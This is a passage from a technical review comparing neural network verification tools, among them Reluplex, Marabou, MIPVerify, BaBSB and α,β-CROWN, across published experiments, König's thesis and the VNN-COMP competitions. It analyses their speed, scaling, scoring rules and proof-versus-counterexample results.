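The paper describes these times both as per call and as per round, but they must refer to a batch of calls, since 30 million calls of 2.5 seconds each would take more than two years. The simplex solver took nearly as long for one iteration as for a complete solution, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the fixed time needed for presolve and for preparing the first tableau. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against starting a general-purpose solver from scratch for each of millions of tiny problems. It is weaker evidence about Marabou's own simplex engine, which can keep its tableau from one subproblem to the next.

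Moving the linear program to a GPU did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues also tried PDLP, a Google solver that uses matrix products instead of pivots. It was accurate when it converged, but under a strict iteration limit it often returned no valid bound. By contrast, β-CROWN and the dual simplex method that Gurobi ran still give a valid bound when stopped early.

### When tighter bounds win

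A tighter bound saves time only if it removes enough subproblems to make up for the extra work on each one. In the two-ReLU example, a little extra work removes all the splitting. The first pass gave y ≤ x₁ + 2, so any input that violates the requirement must have x₁ ≥ 0.5, and the verifier can discard the rest of the box. In the remaining region, each z lies between −0.5 and 2, and the upper edge of each triangle drops to 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so the requirement holds.

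Clip-and-Verify applies this step, which its developers call relaxed clipping, to thousands of subproblems at once. It costs little, since each new limit on an input follows from a short formula. A stronger version, complete clipping, also tightens the bounds of selected hidden neurons with the multiplier method above. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on three competition benchmarks, and both versions solved the same number of queries on each. The ratios below follow from their totals:

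| Benchmark | Subproblems, relaxed clipping | Subproblems, complete clipping | Cost per subproblem | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers (lsnc) | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 10.7 times higher | 14% shorter |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 1.9 times higher | 12% longer |
| Networks in computer systems (nn4sys) | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 2.6 times higher | 2.4 times as long |

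The tighter bounds were worth using only on the controller benchmark, where they removed more than 90% of the subproblems. On the third benchmark, they removed about 7% but more than doubled the running time.

The tighter method has a clearer advantage on harder queries. Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on stability properties for a simulated quadrotor, where the verifier has to cover a large range of physical states rather than a small region around one input. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days. Relaxed clipping finished in about 58 hours and complete clipping in about 22. For a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after roughly 1.5 billion subproblems. Modestly tighter bounds near the top of the search tree can remove whole branches, and the deeper the tree, the more this saves.

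Tighter relaxations than the triangle have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with a GPU verifier that uses a tighter relaxation and the same rule for choosing which neurons to split. On the smallest CIFAR-10 network, the tighter verifier needed about 12,000 branches on average, compared with 510,000 for β-CROWN, but it processed only about 31 branches per second, so β-CROWN still finished sooner on average. α,β-CROWN now includes cutting planes that fit into the backward pass, so it can tighten the relaxation while still processing subproblems in batches.

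Even slower methods can be worthwhile on very small networks. For fully connected networks with 100 or 200 neurons per layer, Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the time budget computing hidden-layer bounds with Gurobi's mixed-integer solver before starting the GPU search. They found the tighter bounds quite helpful, but they say the method does not scale to larger networks.

All of these measurements come from developers of β-CROWN and its successors, who had good reason to tune their own method more carefully than the linear programs they compared it with. A simplex solver built for this task could narrow the gap, but the gap would have to shrink by a factor of hundreds or thousands before simplex got through subproblems faster than bound propagation. A simplex-based verifier therefore has to make up the difference by needing far fewer subproblems.

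## Published head-to-head comparisons outside the competition

Researchers have compared the three families since 2017, and the results show whether simplex-based verifiers avoid enough subproblems to keep up with the other two. Developers have since replaced or rewritten most of the tools tested from 2017 to 2022, so those experiments are mainly of historical interest, but they still show how SMT solvers took an early lead on one benchmark and lost it in the same year.

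### ACAS Xu and Reluplex's original times

Simplex-based SMT verification began with ACAS Xu. Seven values fully describe an encounter. To speed up lookups, the designers fixed two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and produced a separate network for each combination. This gave 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

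Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and used Reluplex to search for a violation of each. The averages below follow from their totals:

| Property | Requirement | Results | Total time | Average per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 110 hours | 2.7 hours |
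| 2 | Similar encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 UNSAT, 35 SAT | 23 hours | 38 minutes |
| 3, 4 | Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 84 UNSAT | 11 hours | 8 minutes |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | Consistent advice within one region, on one network each | 4 UNSAT | 89 hours | 22 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – |
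| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 SAT | 11 hours | 11 hours |

Reluplex solved 166 of 171 queries in about 244 hours. Its 35 counterexamples (SAT answers) to property 2 were acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 was a real inconsistency with the original lookup table, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

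Verification time depended heavily on the size of the input region. On one network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness around a particular point when each input could move by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each could move by up to 0.1.

Katz and colleagues also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries, each asking whether one output could reach a given constant. All eight were satisfiable, and each solver had four hours per query. Reluplex solved seven of them in under 10 seconds each and the last in 93 seconds. Among the SMT solvers, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Katz and colleagues attributed these poor results to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic. Gurobi solved three queries in one second each, faster than Reluplex, and timed out on the other five. According to its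 logs, it timed out on exactly the queries where it could not avoid case splitting.

In 2017 this comparison was good evidence for a solver that handles ReLUs directly, but weaker evidence against mixed-integer programming, because Gurobi's running time depends heavily on how the user encodes the network.

### Mixed-integer programming against Reluplex

Tjeng and colleagues reported that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to a handwritten digit that makes a small classifier choose a particular wrong class. They defined the size of a change as the largest amount by which any single pixel changed.

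The comparison has two weaknesses. Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify themselves but took Reluplex's times from a 2018 paper by Weng and colleagues, so some of the gap may come from different machines. The task also favours an optimiser, because Reluplex has to approximate the smallest change through a series of queries. But ten queries are enough to narrow an interval to about a thousandth of its width, so this would explain a gap of about ten times, not hundreds.

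Tjeng and colleagues learned more about the MILP approach itself by removing one optimisation at a time. They used a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and ε = 0.1:

| Version of MIPVerify | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| Full version | 3.5 s |
| Always computes neuron bounds with linear programs, skipping interval arithmetic | 7.8 s |
| Computes neuron bounds over all possible images, not just those within ε | 58 s |
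| Uses one constant M in place of the separate bounds l and u | 4,598 s |

Replacing l and u, the separate lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input, with a single constant M made the verifier about 1,300 times slower. If a neuron's input lies between −1 and 9, the relaxed encoding with separate bounds allows an output of at most 0.9 when the input is zero. With M = 9, the larger bound in absolute value, it allows up to 4.5, although the true output is 0. The looser encoding leaves more for the search to resolve. Tjeng and colleagues say that three of the four earlier MILP verifiers used a single constant. Gurobi's five timeouts in the Reluplex experiment may therefore be partly due to the encoding Katz and colleagues used.

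The same paper shows that results on one network may not carry over to another of the same size. Two classifiers with the same architecture but different training averaged 121 and 546 unstable neurons, and took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image to verify, respectively. On the largest network in the study, which had 107,496 ReLUs, MIPVerify reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images. That network was trained with a method designed to make robustness easier to prove.

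### Branch and bound against both

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, compared early versions of all three approaches on one machine. Each method ran on one desktop processor core without a GPU, with 20 gigabytes of memory and a two-hour limit per property. The SMT solvers were Reluplex and Planet. Bunel and colleagues wrote their own MILP encoding for Gurobi and built several branch-and-bound verifiers that also used Gurobi to solve linear programs.

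Reluplex solved 149 of 188 ACAS Xu properties (79.26%), the most of any existing method. The strongest new verifier, BaBSB, solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour. It took about a hundredth of Reluplex's time to solve the same share of properties.

BaBSB did not win by processing subproblems quickly. A closer analysis gave these average times per subproblem:

| Method | Family | Time per subproblem |
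|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | Branch and bound | 1.81 s |
| Reluplex | SMT | 0.30 s |
| MIPplanet | MILP | 0.017 s |
| Planet | SMT | 0.0015 s |

BaBSB spent six times as long on each subproblem as Reluplex and about 1,200 times as long as Planet, but it needed far fewer subproblems. After every split, it used linear programs to recompute the bounds on all the neurons. It split the input region instead of the ReLUs, and before each split it used a fast, loose bound to estimate which of the five inputs would be best to divide. Choosing the input this way cut the number of subproblems by a factor of ten compared with always dividing the widest input.

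Reluplex's relaxation was also looser than the triangle because it limited a neuron's output to the constant u, while the triangle's upper edge slopes. In the earlier two-ReLU example, this limits each hidden neuron to 2 and the output to 4, which is no better than interval arithmetic. A solver with this relaxation has to split more often, however efficient its simplex engine is.

The experiment also used different linear programming solvers for the two sides, with the open-source GLPK for Reluplex and Planet and Gurobi for the other methods. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), the extended version of the study, warns readers to keep this "key difference" in mind. A faster solver could have shortened Reluplex's time per subproblem, but it would not have tightened the relaxation or improved the choice of splits.

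The advantage also depended on the benchmark. On 500 properties of a shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions, most methods finished in about ten seconds, and the SMT and MILP solvers were very fast. BaBSB's splitting method suits ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs. Choosing a split takes more computation as the number of inputs grows, and image classifiers have hundreds or thousands.

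For convolutional networks, the extended study therefore proposed BaBSR, the verifier that Wang and colleagues later compared with β-CROWN. BaBSR splits ReLUs and computes hidden-neuron bounds with quick formulas, but it still solves one linear program per subproblem, which took more than two seconds on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. According to the study, the time saved on each branch often makes up for the extra branches.

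### Marabou against earlier versions of itself

Marabou's developers also found that the original Reluplex procedure was a weak point. It repairs one neuron at a time and may break other constraints when it does. DeepSoI, which replaced it as Marabou's default, measures how far the current solution is from satisfying all the ReLUs. In the worked example, the first linear solution had h₁ = 1.5 where the real ReLU would output 1, and h₂ was correct, so the total violation was 0.5. DeepSoI tries to reduce the total violation to zero, which would give a counterexample. If it cannot, the solver splits the neuron it estimates has the largest effect on the total.

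*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), by Haoze Wu and three other Marabou developers, compares Marabou's Reluplex procedure with DeepSoI on 990 queries. The networks included classifiers for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. Reluplex solved 263 queries and DeepSoI solved 730. Three of the eleven benchmark groups contained 270 queries in total, of which Reluplex solved none and DeepSoI solved 200.

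The average running times in this comparison cover only the queries that each procedure solved, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean a slower procedure. On one group of CIFAR-10 queries, DeepSoI solved 74 and averaged 261 seconds, while Reluplex solved 33 and averaged 166 seconds. DeepSoI's average probably includes harder queries that Reluplex did not solve.

Wu and colleagues later compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications:

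- Alternating Loop asks whether a robot's navigation network can get stuck in a loop.
- DeepCert tests whether a traffic-sign classifier keeps its answer when haze covers the image.
- The activation-pattern queries ask whether a chosen pattern of active and inactive neurons in an ACAS Xu network guarantees a particular advisory.
- VeriX repeatedly queries a digit classifier to find which pixels are enough to determine its answer.

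Each version ran on one CPU core with 8 gigabytes of memory, a one-hour limit per query and no external solver. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries (57%) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35%). Its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the old version.

Marabou 2.0 was not faster on every query. For one robot controller, the old version timed out on all five queries, while Marabou 2.0 proved each one UNSAT in 6 to 14 minutes. On a SAT query for another controller, the old version found a loop in 17 seconds, while Marabou 2.0 took 71 seconds. A SAT search can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, so a better solver will still sometimes be slower on individual queries.

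The evaluation shows that Marabou improved a great deal. Because it includes no other verifiers, it cannot show whether Marabou caught up with GPU verifiers, which were improving over the same years.

### König's comparison of eight verifiers

König's thesis reports a broader comparison than any of these experiments, and König was not introducing a new verifier. König collected 79 networks from earlier research, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for CIFAR-10, and tested local robustness on 100 images per network. The main perturbation size was ε = 0.012, with eight others between 0.004 and 0.04. The experiments took about 16 CPU years and one GPU year.

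Five verifiers ran on CPUs, each limited to one core, 3 gigabytes of memory and one hour per query. Three ran on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card with the same time limit and no separate memory limit. König left every tool on its default settings. At ε = 0.012, the ReLU networks without pooling layers gave 2,500 queries for each dataset:

| Verifier | Hardware | Digits solved | CIFAR-10 solved |
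|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 (90%) | 1,828 (73%) |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 (84%) | 1,639 (66%) |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 (48%) | 2,332 (93%) |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 (72%) | 841 (34%) |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 (70%) | 76 (3%) |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 (40%) | 400 (16%) |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 (35%) | 915 (37%) |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 (14%) | 307 (12%) |

The best GPU tool solved more than twice as many queries as Marabou on the digit dataset and almost six times as many on CIFAR-10. BaBSB, which had clearly outperformed Reluplex on ACAS Xu, solved fewer queries than Marabou on both datasets because its method of splitting the input region does not suit images.

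Marabou also did poorly on other kinds of network. It was the only CPU tool in the study that supported ReLU networks with max-pooling layers, and it solved 5 of the 400 digit queries on them, while α,β-CROWN solved 128. It also supports sigmoid activations, but it solved none of the 600 digit queries on networks that use them.

### Measuring what a tool adds

A tool's marginal contribution is the number of queries that it alone solves in a group of tools. This measure can undervalue tools that solve the same queries. Suppose tools A and B solve the same 60 queries, and tool C solves 10 different ones. Removing either A or B loses nothing because the other remains. A and B therefore each have a marginal contribution of zero and C has 10, although a user needs A or B to solve the 60 queries.

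The Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, avoids this problem. The tools join the group one at a time, and a tool's Shapley value is the number of queries it adds, averaged over every possible order. In the example, A adds 60 queries in the half of the orders where it comes before B and none in the other half, so its Shapley value is 30. B's is also 30 and C's is 10, and the three values add up to the 70 queries that the group solves.

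For a group V of n tools, the Shapley value of tool v is

φ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ [s(P ∪ {v}) − s(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders, P is the set of tools that arrive before v, and s counts the queries that at least one tool in a set solves.

Among the five CPU tools at ε = 0.012, Marabou's Shapley value on digits was 312 out of 1,913 queries, or 16%, compared with 32% for VeriNet and 31% for nnenum. Marabou solved only 20 queries that no other CPU tool solved. Across all nine perturbation sizes, however, it solved 784 such digit queries, the most of the five, followed by VeriNet with 411. Marabou was far behind most CPU tools for small perturbations and competitive or better for large ones. On CIFAR-10, it solved 8 queries that no other CPU tool solved.

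To compare CPU and GPU tools, König divided the GPU tools' time limit by 46.9, the price ratio between two cloud machines, which left them about 77 seconds per query. Marginal contribution here is a tool's share of the queries that exactly one tool solved. On digits, over all nine perturbation sizes, Marabou's share was 44%, ahead of VeriNet with 24% and MN-BaB with 14%. α,β-CROWN's share was 3%, although it solved twice as many queries as Marabou in total, because other tools also solved nearly everything that it did. At ε = 0.012 alone, Marabou's share was only 6%.

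The Shapley values in the tables that combine CPU and GPU tools do not match the definition. At ε = 0.012, nnenum solved 1,754 digit queries. It comes first in an eighth of the possible orderings of the eight tools, so its Shapley value must be at least 219, or about 9% of the 2,500 queries, but the table lists 3%. The marginal contributions are a safer guide for comparing the two groups.

König repeated the analysis on results from the 2022 competition. On convolutional and residual networks, Marabou solved 122 queries and α,β-CROWN solved 312, but Marabou solved 36 that no other tool did, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN. In the other two categories, Marabou solved no queries that the other tools missed.

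Marabou's share of the marginal contribution on digits rises from 44% to 61% when König counts only UNSAT answers, so its unique results there were mostly UNSAT. These results are valuable because an attack cannot supply them, but they are harder to trust because no other tool in the study confirmed them. A wrong UNSAT answer on a query that no other tool solved would increase Marabou's contribution. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened often, but checkable proofs would settle the question.

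### How the set-up can mislead

Published comparisons often become outdated as the tools change. König ran Marabou and the other CPU tools through DNNV, which translates queries into each tool's format, and acknowledges that DNNV's copy of VeriNet was older than the standalone release. The version of Marabou could also matter a great deal, given the gap between Marabou 2.0 and its predecessor. The GPU tools have improved since König's experiments too, so updating only Marabou would unfairly favor it.

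Default settings and file formats can make an algorithm look weaker than it is. On CIFAR-10, each of the five CPU tools returned an error other than a timeout or a lack of memory on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 queries, and many of these errors came from unsupported network structures. Marabou's 16% therefore depends as much on which networks it could load through DNNV as on its search. This difference matters when comparing simplex with bound propagation, though it might not matter to a practitioner who needs an answer today.

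α,β-CROWN had trouble with its defaults as well. It solved 504 fewer CIFAR-10 queries than BaDNB, and König reports that most of the errors it returned there were undefined. Its dominance over the other GPU entries in the 2022 competition came with settings chosen by its own team.

Memory limits can have a similar effect. Of the 1,499 digit queries that Marabou failed to solve at ε = 0.012, 906 timed out and 593 ran out of memory. Raising the memory limit might not have helped much, since most of nnenum's memory failures became timeouts when König gave it 30 gigabytes instead of 3. The one-core limit also prevented Marabou from dividing a query among several threads, although a user with many queries could still run one on each core.

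Some comparisons leave out a whole family of verifiers. DNNV could not run MIPVerify on local robustness queries, so König's study has no dedicated MILP pipeline. MN-BaB can use a full MILP encoding, but only as one of several modes. The early experiments include MILP solvers, but compare them with Reluplex rather than with modern GPU tools.

A two-hour time limit like the one Bunel and colleagues used would count many of Reluplex's successes in Katz and colleagues' experiments as failures, although the two studies used different machines. In those experiments, the queries that Reluplex solved for property 1 took 2.7 hours on average, and the query for property 6 took 50 hours. A longer limit could have raised Reluplex's 79% in Bunel and colleagues' comparison, but BaBSB had already solved 98% within an hour.

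A shorter time limit reduces the GPU tools' totals much less. Cutting α,β-CROWN's limit from an hour to about 77 seconds reduced the number of queries it solved on the digit networks from 18,955 to 18,907. For queries still unsolved after about 77 seconds, switching to a different kind of verifier is likely to help more than letting α,β-CROWN continue.

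## What the annual competition shows about speed and scale

In the annual competition, VNN-COMP, developers submit the current version of their own tool and choose its settings, so a poor result is harder to blame on the set-up than in König's study. The competition distorts results in other ways, several of which come from its scoring rules.

### Rules and scoring

An instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which may total at most six hours. The 186 ACAS Xu instances therefore get 116 seconds each, and the 1,080 instances of safeNLP, a benchmark on sentence classifiers, get 20 seconds each.

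Every team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. One has 64 virtual CPUs, 256 gigabytes of memory and no GPU. The others have a GPU but only 8 or 32 virtual CPUs. The organisers then run all the tools, using scripts the teams supply.

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is SAT or UNSAT. A wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing. The organisers rarely know the right answer beforehand, so if two tools disagree, the one that answered SAT must supply an input that violates the property, or the organisers count its answer as wrong.

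The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 and any tool with a negative total gets zero. On ACAS Xu in 2024, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 instances for 1,860 points. Marabou solved 179 for 1,790 points but lost 150 for one answer that the organisers rejected, so it finished with 1,640 points and a scaled score of 88.2. Without the penalty, it would have scored 96.2.

The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, each weighted equally whether it has 21 instances or 1,080. In 2024, the CPU tool nnenum solved 1,398 instances, four more than Marabou, but scored about 180 points lower because more than two thirds of the instances it solved came from one benchmark, safeNLP.

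In earlier years, fast answers also earned a bonus. Brix and colleagues dropped it in 2024, and Kaulen and colleagues did not bring it back in 2025. The scores now show how many queries a tool finishes within the time limit, however quickly it does so, and any comparison of speed has to use the published running times.

### Marabou's record up to 2024

The organisers did not rank the tools in the first competition, in 2020. SAIL (2020), a group at Imperial College London, entered Venus, which uses mixed-integer programming, and VeriNet, which propagates bounds. The group reported that both were among the top performers on several benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN won every edition from 2021 to 2025. Its category wins in 2021 included the marabou-cifar10 benchmark, according to its award certificate (VNN-COMP, 2021).

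Marabou came second in 2023, behind α,β-CROWN. In 2024 it came third in the first published results and fourth after a correction. NeuralSAT and CORA had reported their counterexamples in a format that the scoring scripts did not expect, so the scripts marked correct answers as wrong. When the organisers fixed this, NeuralSAT rose from last place to second, while Marabou's score did not change.

| Tool | Machine | Score as first published | Corrected score | Start-up time |
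|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 1200.0 | 1200.0 | 7.0 s |
| NeuralSAT | GPU | 0 | 1113.1 | 0.3 s |
| PyRAT | CPU | 1000.8 | 1000.8 | 3.5 s |
| **Marabou** | CPU | 751.0 | 751.0 | 1.1 s |
| nnenum | CPU | 572.5 | 572.5 | 0.9 s |
| NNV | CPU | 530.0 | 530.0 | 23.5 s |
| CORA | GPU | 251.7 | 439.5 | 9.9 s |
| NeVer2 | GPU | 262.3 | 262.3 | 1.5 s |

In the corrected ranking, tools on GPU machines hold the top two places and CPU tools the next four. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all 12 benchmarks in this regular track. Marabou scored zero on safeNLP, where the organisers rejected 402 of its answers. If they had ignored those answers instead of penalising them, Marabou would have scored 62.5 on that benchmark and about 813 overall, still behind PyRAT.

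### Results by type of network

The next table gives the number of UNSAT and SAT answers, in that order, that the organisers accepted as correct in 2024 for the winner and the three best CPU tools. A dash means the tool has no result on the benchmark.

| Network type | Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | acasxu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 + 47 | 134 + 45 | 137 + 47 | 139 + 46 |
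| Fully connected | tllverifybench | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 15 + 17 | 13 + 17 | 15 + 17 | 2 + 16 |
| Fully connected | safenlp | 4,000 | 1,080 | 421 + 659 | 300 + 375 | 277 + 586 | 321 + 642 |
| Fully connected | dist-shift | 342,000 to 855,000 | 72 | 63 + 8 | 62 + 7 | 63 + 8 | – |
| Fully connected | cora | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 24 + 134 | 22 + 134 | 22 + 128 | 20 + 6 |
| Convolutional | collins-rul-cnn | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 30 + 32 | 30 + 32 | 30 + 28 | 30 + 32 |
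| Convolutional | metaroom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 91 + 7 | 46 + 7 | 91 + 6 | 44 + 2 |
| Residual | cifar100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 117 + 32 | 0 + 30 | 67 + 25 | – |
| Residual | tinyimagenet | 3.6 million | 200 | 131 + 43 | 0 + 43 | 48 + 31 | – |
| Mixed | linearizenn | 203,000 | 60 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 0 |
| Mixed | cgan | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 | 8 + 13 | 0 + 13 | 8 + 13 | 6 + 11 |
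| Mixed | nn4sys | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 + 0 | 24 + 0 | 53 + 0 | 22 + 0 |

Marabou matched the winner on two benchmarks. In collins-rul-cnn, which the aerospace company Collins proposed, convolutional networks estimate how much useful life an aircraft component has left. In linearizenn, the task is to show that a network steering an aircraft along a taxiway stays close to a simpler, piecewise linear controller. Marabou also came close to the winner on cora, dist-shift, tllverifybench and ACAS Xu.

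Five of these six benchmarks use networks with at most 1.1 million parameters. The sixth, tllverifybench, has networks with up to 67 million, but they have only two inputs and many of their weights are zero. On the residual image classifiers in cifar100 and tinyimagenet, which have at least 2.5 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 117 and 131 properties respectively, while Marabou proved none.

Marabou solved 24 of the 194 instances in nn4sys, a benchmark of networks that replace parts of computer systems, such as the index that finds a record in a database. This result is harder to interpret because some of the networks have a complicated internal structure, and the counts do not distinguish queries that Marabou could not finish from queries that it could not read.

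Two tools can also solve the same number of instances but scale differently. Both α,β-CROWN and Marabou scored 100 on collins-rul-cnn. α,β-CROWN took 8.7 or 8.8 seconds for each of its 30 proofs. Marabou took 6 to 12 seconds for 21 of them and 32 to 38 seconds for the other nine, which were probably on the largest of the three networks. If so, Marabou's running time was already growing with network size, while α,β-CROWN's was not. Their scores might have differed on networks a few times larger.

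### Proofs and counterexamples

Marabou's score depends much more on counterexamples than on proofs. Leaving out safeNLP, where the rejected answers confuse the count, the totals for the other 11 benchmarks are:

| | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples (SAT) | 334 | 304 | 329 | 113 |
| Proofs (UNSAT) | 871 | 593 | 390 | 322 |

Marabou found 99% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but completed only 45% as many proofs. All of its points on cifar100 (20.1), tinyimagenet (24.7) and cgan (61.9) came from counterexamples.

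Verifiers often find counterexamples without using a solver. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, tries 100 random inputs before it starts any analysis, according to NNV's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP*. Marabou's running times suggest something similar. It returned 45 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, 43 of them after 1.1 seconds, which is how long the program takes to start. Only the other two, which took 83 and 92 seconds, clearly needed a search. α,β-CROWN returned every counterexample on ACAS Xu within 0.6 seconds of its own start-up time.

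The cora benchmark shows how much counterexamples can distort a score. It consists of image classifiers, some trained without any protection against attack, and 134 of the 158 instances that α,β-CROWN solved were SAT, meaning that a counterexample exists. nnenum and Marabou were almost equally good at proving properties, the part that requires a verifier, with 20 and 22 proofs. But nnenum found only 6 counterexamples and Marabou found 134, so Marabou scored 98.7 and nnenum 16.5.

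Proofs are a better test of the methods compared here than counterexamples, because an attack program with no simplex engine or bound propagation could find most of the counterexamples. The gap in proofs between Marabou and α,β-CROWN is much larger than 751 against 1200. Fast counterexamples are still useful to someone looking for faults in a network.

### How much of the gap comes from the GPU

Marabou, PyRAT and nnenum all ran on the machine with 64 virtual CPUs, so the differences between their results are not due to hardware. PyRAT splits the problem when its set-based bounds are too loose, so its method is closer to α,β-CROWN's than to Marabou's. It proved 67 properties on cifar100 and 48 on tinyimagenet, while Marabou proved none on either. On metaroom it proved 91, as many as α,β-CROWN and about twice as many as Marabou.

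Outside safeNLP, α,β-CROWN completed 481 more proofs than Marabou. PyRAT, which ran without a GPU, completed 203 more than Marabou, or 42% of that gap. The GPU may not account for all of the remaining 278, because α,β-CROWN also computes bounds and chooses splits differently, and about half of the 278 come from nn4sys alone. Running α,β-CROWN on the CPU machine would separate the effect of the GPU from that of the algorithm, but the competition does not include such a run.

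nnenum is a useful comparison because it solves linear programs, by default with GLPK, though it tries cheaper approximations first. On the larger networks it ran into much the same limits as Marabou, with 44 proofs on metaroom against Marabou's 46, and 22 on nn4sys against 24. This is what one would expect if linear programs hold both tools back on such networks, although the two may also fail for different reasons.

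CPU tools can verify some properties of very large networks, because difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons as well as the number of parameters. The 2024 competition had an extended track for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams had voted for, and Marabou has no results in it. One of its benchmarks uses VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The CPU tool nnenum proved 13 properties on it, against 18 for α,β-CROWN and 10 for PyRAT. Some of the properties allow only a single pixel of the image to change, so few neurons become unstable.

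On ACAS Xu, nnenum was faster than every other tool in this comparison. It solved 185 of the 186 instances, each in under six seconds. The table gives running times in seconds, including start-up, for a selection of instances:

| Instance | Answer | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | UNSAT | 7.80 | 3.70 | 6.09 | 1.17 |
| 0 | UNSAT | 9.87 | 7.87 | 8.11 | 1.51 |
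| 35 | UNSAT | 10.2 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 3.34 |
| 73 | UNSAT | 11.7 | 78.3 | unsolved | 5.84 |
| 65 | UNSAT | 21.6 | unsolved | unsolved | 5.43 |
| 54 | SAT | 7.07 | 4.44 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| 47 | SAT | 7.40 | 30.8 | 92.4 | 1.73 |

Marabou left five UNSAT instances unsolved, and nnenum proved each of them in 1.9 to 5.8 seconds on the same type of machine. A verifier that solves linear programs on a CPU can therefore be very fast on networks with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. Marabou's longer times on ACAS Xu must come from its search strategy or its implementation, not from linear programming itself.

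Marabou was still much faster than Reluplex, the solver it replaced. The instances appear to be ordered by ACAS Xu property number, so the first 45 would be property 1 on each of the 45 networks. Reluplex solved 41 of those in 2017, taking 2.7 hours each on average. Marabou solved all 45 in 2024, taking at most 54 seconds each, though it had 64 virtual CPUs.

### Start-up time

α,β-CROWN takes about 7 seconds to start, load its libraries and read the network, and Marabou takes about 1. The organisers estimate this start-up time by running each tool on trivial networks and taking the shortest time. In 2024 they used the estimate only to adjust the time limits, so tools lost no points for starting slowly.

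Start-up time distorts the running times on easy queries. On instance 105 in the table above, Marabou took 6.09 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 7.80. Without the start-up time, Marabou needed about 5.0 seconds and α,β-CROWN about 0.8. nnenum and PyRAT needed 0.3 seconds or less.

Even Marabou's 5.0 seconds may not be solving time. It finished more than 30 of the ACAS Xu proofs in almost exactly 6.1 seconds and none in less, and almost all its other times are a whole number of seconds above that. This suggests that the competition version spent about five seconds in a fixed stage before returning a result. Differences of a few seconds between these tools are therefore weak evidence about simplex or bound propagation. The instances that took one tool ten seconds and another more than a minute are more informative.

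Start-up time matters to a user who launches the program separately for each of many small queries. A thousand launches alone take about 18 minutes with Marabou and nearly two hours with α,β-CROWN. This delay could add up for VeriX, which makes many queries to one classifier. Keeping the program in memory between queries avoids most of it. Brix and colleagues suggest a batch-processing mode for future competitions, which would measure this case properly.

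### What Marabou added to the winner

In König's analysis of the 2022 results, Marabou still solved 36 queries that no other entrant solved. It had much less room to contribute in the 2024 competition.

Across the 12 regular benchmarks in 2024, Marabou could have proved at most three instances that α,β-CROWN left unsolved. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in seven of the benchmarks. It left some unsolved in cora and cifar100, but Marabou solved none of those either (PyRAT solved one, in cifar100). In the remaining three benchmarks, dist-shift, metaroom and tinyimagenet, α,β-CROWN left 29 instances unsolved, 26 of them in tinyimagenet, where Marabou proved nothing.

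This counts against running Marabou alongside α,β-CROWN on queries like those in the competition, with settings that each team chose for it. It does not contradict König's results on handwritten digits, which came from default settings and different networks.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

Eight teams submitted tools in 2025. One withdrew during the evaluation, and Kaulen and colleagues rank the other seven, which do not include Marabou. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third, followed by CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox, a new entrant.

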